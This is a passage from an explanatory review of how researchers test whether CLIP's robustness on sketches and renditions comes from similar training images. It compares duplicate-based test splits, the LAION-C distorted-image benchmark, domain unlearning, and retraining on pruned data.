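But this explanation predicts too small a loss from pruning. A 13% decrease in the average would lower accuracy by 5.4 points only if accuracy rose by about 90 points with every tenfold increase in frequency, which is far too steep. CLIP must therefore have lost something more specific than violins and drawings in general, most likely drawings of violins. If pruning removed half of them and accuracy depended only on their number, a rise of 18 points per tenfold increase would explain the observed loss.

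This suggests that composition keeps accuracy from collapsing and that drawings of the tested objects raise it further. How much each contributes depends on how many such drawings survived pruning. Researchers could make a first estimate of that number without training another CLIP model by combining the classifiers that Mayilvahanan and colleagues built in 2024 to find renditions with the tagger that Udandarao and colleagues used to find objects.

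ObjectNet contains photographs rather than drawings, so explaining CLIP's lead there by composition would mean that CLIP can combine a familiar object with an unusual viewpoint or background. The Freiburg experiments did not test this because they varied only the style.

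## Tests that do not retrain on pruned data

Retraining CLIP on pruned data takes days of computing per run. It also requires the original training images, which OpenAI never released for its own models. Researchers have therefore tried three approaches that need less computing. They compare accuracy on test images with and without copies in the training data, make new test images that the web is unlikely to contain, or try to erase a style from a trained CLIP model.

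### Comparing test images with and without copies

When Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP in 2021, they considered removing copies of test images before training. They would have had to know every future test set in advance, or retrain for each new one, so they left the copies in and estimated their effect. For each of 35 datasets, they took three steps:

1. They ran a duplicate detector on the test images, inspected the matches by eye and chose a similarity threshold.
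2. They put the test images above the threshold into a group called Overlap and the others into a group called Clean.
3. They measured CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on Clean and on the full test set, called All. The difference is the estimated inflation.

If a share p of the test images overlaps, then

acc(All) − acc(Clean) = p · [acc(Overlap) − acc(Clean)]

If only a small share p of the test images have copies, those copies can't raise CLIP's overall score by much, however much they help on those images. For example, if 2% of the images have copies and CLIP is 20 points more accurate on those, its overall score rises by only 0.4 points.

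The median overlap was 2.2% and the mean 3.2%, and nine datasets had none. Overall accuracy rarely changed by more than 0.1 points. The largest increase was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a test of bird species with 12.1% overlap, so CLIP was about five points more accurate on the overlapping images than on the rest. Country211, where CLIP has to name the country a photograph comes from, had the most overlap (21.5%), but accuracy increased by only 0.2 points. The captions of the copies often didn't mention the location, so CLIP could not have learned the answer from them.

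Radford and colleagues first searched for duplicates with CLIP's own embeddings, but gave this up because the similarity scores were unreliable. Different objects that people would describe in the same way, such as two soccer balls, had almost perfect similarity. Copies of an image with fine texture, such as fur or stripes, could have surprisingly low similarity if they had been resized by different methods. The team instead trained a ResNet-50 to match an image with cropped, resized, compressed, slightly rotated or recoloured versions of itself and to separate it from all other images. The problems with CLIP's embeddings add to the doubts about the LAION near-duplicate counts, which come from a CLIP encoder. They matter less for matched pruning, which is meant to remove lookalikes as well as copies.

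The researchers acknowledged that they could not tell how many copies the detector had missed among 400 million images, and that the two groups of test images might differ in difficulty. In Kinetics-700, a set of video clips, many of the overlapping images were black frames between scenes, and accuracy on them was about 20 points lower. Such differences can hide a real benefit from copies or make one appear where there is none. Of the five datasets where accuracy on the two groups clearly differed, two had lower accuracy on the overlapping images. Retraining avoids the difference in difficulty because it compares two models on the same test images.

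### Later duplicate checks

The difference in difficulty is also the main objection that Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) raise in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*. They call OpenAI's analysis "not rigorous" because it assumes that overlapping images come from the same distribution as the rest of the test set. In their own test, they removed test images that closely matched an image in YFCC100M, a collection of about 100 million Flickr photographs, and evaluated CLIP again. Accuracy fell on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs also come from Flickr, but rose on Stylized ImageNet, which consists of ImageNet photographs that software has repainted with the textures of paintings. They concluded that overlap may explain at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts.

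Wang and colleagues' probe has the same flaw as the analysis they criticise, because it changes the test set but not the model. The ImageNet-V2 photographs it removed may simply have been easier. Testing an ImageNet-trained model on the same reduced set would have helped to rule this out. Wang and colleagues also found the duplicates with a CLIP encoder, a method OpenAI had rejected. And CLIP's training data included only a filtered part of YFCC100M, about 15 million images, so some of the matching photographs may not have been in it.

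Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter procedure in *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions for Visually Grounded Understanding*. They trained a model related to CLIP on 30 million web images with long captions, then searched for copies of their test images with a copy-detection model. At the threshold they used, it flagged 1,195 pairs. When the researchers looked at these pairs, they found real copies of only 15 of the 25,417 test images, so an automatic count would have been far too high.

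Woo and colleagues removed the 15 images and remeasured how often each of three models ranked the correct image or caption first. The average changed by at most 0.02 points for any model. This is good evidence that copies did not affect their comparison, but weak evidence about how much a copy helps, because removing so few images could hardly have changed the averages by more than about 0.1 points. The training data and tests also differ from those in the pruning experiments.

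### Why duplicate checks miss shared style

Duplicate checks can detect sample contamination but not domain contamination. A good copy detector treats two different pencil drawings of a violin as unrelated, so a test drawing goes into the Clean group even if the training data contains many similar drawings. Accuracy on the Clean group therefore includes any benefit CLIP got from training on images in the same style.

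A detector that recognised style would not solve this, because it would put nearly every image in ImageNet-Sketch into the Overlap group and leave almost nothing to compare it with. To find out what CLIP can do without drawings, researchers need a model that has not learned from them.

On ImageNet-Sketch, the estimated benefit from near-copies is far smaller than the loss from matched pruning, and training CLIP without renditions caused a much larger loss still. Radford and colleagues suspected an effect of style in 2021, writing that CLIP's large improvement on ImageNet-R probably reflected the "significant amounts of creative content" in its training data.

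### Making images that are rare on the web

Another way to avoid familiar styles is to test CLIP on images unlike any in its training data. Radford and colleagues searched that data and found almost no images similar to MNIST's handwritten digits. CLIP classified 88% of the digits correctly, while a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels of MNIST's training images got 92.5%. The researchers took this as a sign that CLIP mostly avoids the problem of unfamiliar images by training on so much data that few test images are unfamiliar.

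Li and colleagues set out to produce unfamiliar images deliberately. Their benchmark, LAION-C, starts from ImageNet validation photographs, which they sorted into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair. They chose 273 photographs per class and applied six distortions to each, at five strengths, which gives about 131,000 images:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the photograph with another picture of a similar average colour.
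- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and misaligns the colours.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches of other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.

The older benchmark, ImageNet-C, uses blur, noise, compression and similar damage, and Li and colleagues easily found LAION images with the same defects. Their evidence that LAION-C's distortions are unfamiliar is indirect. Models perform worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, and it is further from LAION on a standard measure of distance between image collections (about 70, compared with 40 for ImageNet-C). Both results could partly reflect heavier damage to the images, since a badly damaged photograph is hard to recognise even if that kind of damage is common.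 Photo mosaics and glitch art also exist on the web, so it is safer to describe LAION-C's distortions as rare in LAION than as absent from it.

Nineteen people classified the distorted images in a laboratory after looking at each for 2.5 seconds. The table compares their accuracy with that of some of the 58 vision models that Li and colleagues tested. Accuracies are in percent, and LAION-C scores are averages over all distortions and strengths.

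| Model or observer | Ordinary ImageNet | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 81.2 | 19.9 |
| EfficientNet-B3, trained on ImageNet | 82.3 | 33.2 |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP training on LAION, then fine-tuned | 85.4 | 36.4 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on a larger labelled ImageNet collection, then fine-tuned | 85.5 | 47.1 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI's CLIP, then fine-tuned | 88.3 | 57.8 |
| EVA-G, the best model tested | 89.8 | 67.5 |
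| Average person | – | 47.0 |
| Best person | – | 55.2 |

The large web-trained models beat the best person, which is evidence that they can handle some unusual images and that their robustness does not come only from familiar test sets. But the ViT-B/32, the design used in the pruning experiments, scored only three points higher than an EfficientNet-B3 trained on ImageNet alone, and well below the ViT-B/16 without CLIP training. At this size, training on web data brought no clear advantage on LAION-C. The comparison with the ViT-B/16 is rough because that model processes images in finer patches.

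Most of the web-trained models had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so their scores are not zero-shot results. Fine-tuning can reduce robustness. When Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to CLIP's image features using ImageNet's labels, accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet but fell by 4.7 on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch.

High accuracy on LAION-C does not always mean that a model recognises the object. The Stickers and Geometric Shapes distortions hide more than 60% of the object at the lowest strength and more than 90% at the highest. The best models did far better than people on both, and Li and colleagues suspect the models used the visible parts of the background. Models and people also tended to make mistakes on different images.

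### What distorted photographs cannot show about drawings

Several LAION-C distortions, such as Mosaic and Vertical Lines, break up an object's outline but roughly preserve its colours, whereas a pencil drawing keeps the outline and discards most of the colour and texture. Artists also simplify, exaggerate and follow conventions, such as drawing the sun with rays, and no distortion of a photograph reproduces these changes. A model could therefore do well on LAION-C and badly on sketches, or the other way round.

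Results from Wang and colleagues show that zero-shot CLIP can recognize objects much better in artworks and other renditions than in photographs altered by software. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, OpenAI's CLIP beat an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, by 60.5% to 35.1%. It lost by 26.7% to 39.2% on ImageNet-C, and by 12.7% to 20.2% on Stylized ImageNet, which applies the textures of paintings to photographs. CLIP's lower accuracy on ordinary ImageNet explains much of these deficits, but its large lead on ImageNet-R did not carry over to either dataset.

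Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP does poorly on these test sets because its training data lacked such images, whereas Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C's defects are common on the web. Both could be partly right, since the blurred pictures in LAION may be too few, or too poorly captioned, to make CLIP robust to blur. Neither study can determine how much CLIP's accuracy on sketches depends on similar training images.

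Li and colleagues found that exposure to a distortion during training greatly affects a model's accuracy on it. They fine-tuned a large web-trained model on ImageNet training photographs with the LAION-C distortions applied, and its accuracy on the Vertical Lines distortion rose from 51.2% to 93.6%.

### Making a trained CLIP forget a domain

Unlearning changes a model without training it from scratch. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* uses it to make a ViT-B/32 CLIP model forget DomainNet's photographs, drawings and paintings. The researchers wanted a less contaminated starting point for comparing fine-tuning methods, and considered retraining too expensive.

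They continued CLIP's normal training on 595,000 captioned web images to preserve its general abilities. At the same time, they attached a small classifier to the image encoder and trained it to tell DomainNet images from random noise. The encoder learned to make this impossible. In simplified form, it minimises

L_caption − λ · L_noise

where L_caption is CLIP's usual matching penalty, L_noise is the classifier's error, and λ sets the balance between them. The encoder benefits when the classifier fails, so it learns to give DomainNet images embeddings that look like those of noise.

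As a control, the researchers ran the same caption training without the unlearning. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent.

| Test set | Original CLIP | Caption training only | With unlearning | Loss relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9 | 57.2 | 45.5 | 11.7 |
| DomainNet clip art | 64.3 | 67.0 | 53.0 | 14.0 |
| DomainNet paintings | 54.4 | 53.9 | 47.0 | 6.9 |
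| DomainNet doodles | 12.1 | 8.2 | 0.3 | 7.9 |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5 | 80.7 | 73.3 | 7.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3 | 31.5 | 30.7 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 59.7 | 56.8 | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| ImageNet-Val | 54.2 | 52.0 | 48.8 | 3.2 |

CLIP's accuracy fell by nearly 12 points on DomainNet's sketches but by less than one point on ImageNet-Sketch, where it fell less than on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Apparently, CLIP had become worse at DomainNet's images in particular and kept most of its ability to recognise sketches. Training without renditions, by contrast, reduced accuracy far more on renditions than on photographs.

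Another table in the paper gives different accuracies for what appears to be the same unlearned model, 27.4% on ImageNet-Sketch and 46.0% on ImageNet-Val. With those figures, accuracy still falls less on ImageNet-Sketch (4.1 points) than on ImageNet-Val (6.0 points).

### Forgetting and never having seen

The researchers take the drop in accuracy as evidence that the unlearning worked as intended, but damage to the encoder would also lower accuracy. A CLIP model trained without drawings would not have learned to treat them as noise. It would apply what it had learned from photographs, as CLIP trained on LAION-Natural did. The unlearned model instead scored 0.3% on DomainNet's doodles, which is what guessing among 345 classes would give.

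The opposite error is also possible, because knowledge can remain in a network without affecting its answers. After the unlearning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on ImageNet with their own method, CLIP-DCA, and its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose to 62.2%, higher than the original model's 59.7%. CLIP-DCA may generalise well, or it may have recovered skills that the unlearning had only suppressed. The method also uses 4,096 generated training images in 512 styles, such as pixel art, so the model may have relearned some of the missing styles.

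A direct check would compare the unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the domain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues have already trained suitable models of the same ViT-B/32 design. One could take their CLIP model trained on a random LAION sample, make it forget renditions, and compare it with the one trained on LAION-Natural. If unlearning works, the first model's accuracy on renditions should fall to the second's, while its accuracy on photographs should barely change. The two models should also make similar mistakes and need similar numbers of new drawings to improve. If they did, researchers could use unlearning with more confidence on models too large to retrain.

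### The methods compared

| Method | What it removes | What it holds fixed | Cost | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the test set by duplicates | Test images with copies in the training data | The model | A search of the training data and some inspection by eye | Whether copies raise the overall score, if both groups of images are equally hard |
| New distorted images | Familiar image styles from the test, as far as possible | The model and the photographs underneath | Making and scoring the images | How well a model copes with those particular distortions |
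| Domain unlearning | The model's ability to use images from a chosen dataset | The test images and the model's design | Further training on about 600,000 captioned images, plus the images to forget | How a model performs after forgetting, but not yet how it would perform without ever having seen the domain |
| Matched pruning and retraining | Training images closer to a test image than any ImageNet training image is | The test images, model design and training settings | A search of the training data and several days on eight A100 processors per model | How much accuracy depends on the closest matches, as CLIP similarity measures them |
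| Domain filtering and retraining | Nearly all renditions, along with many ambiguous images | The test images, model design and amount of training data | Thousands of hand-labelled images and training from scratch | How much accuracy on renditions depends on having trained on renditions |
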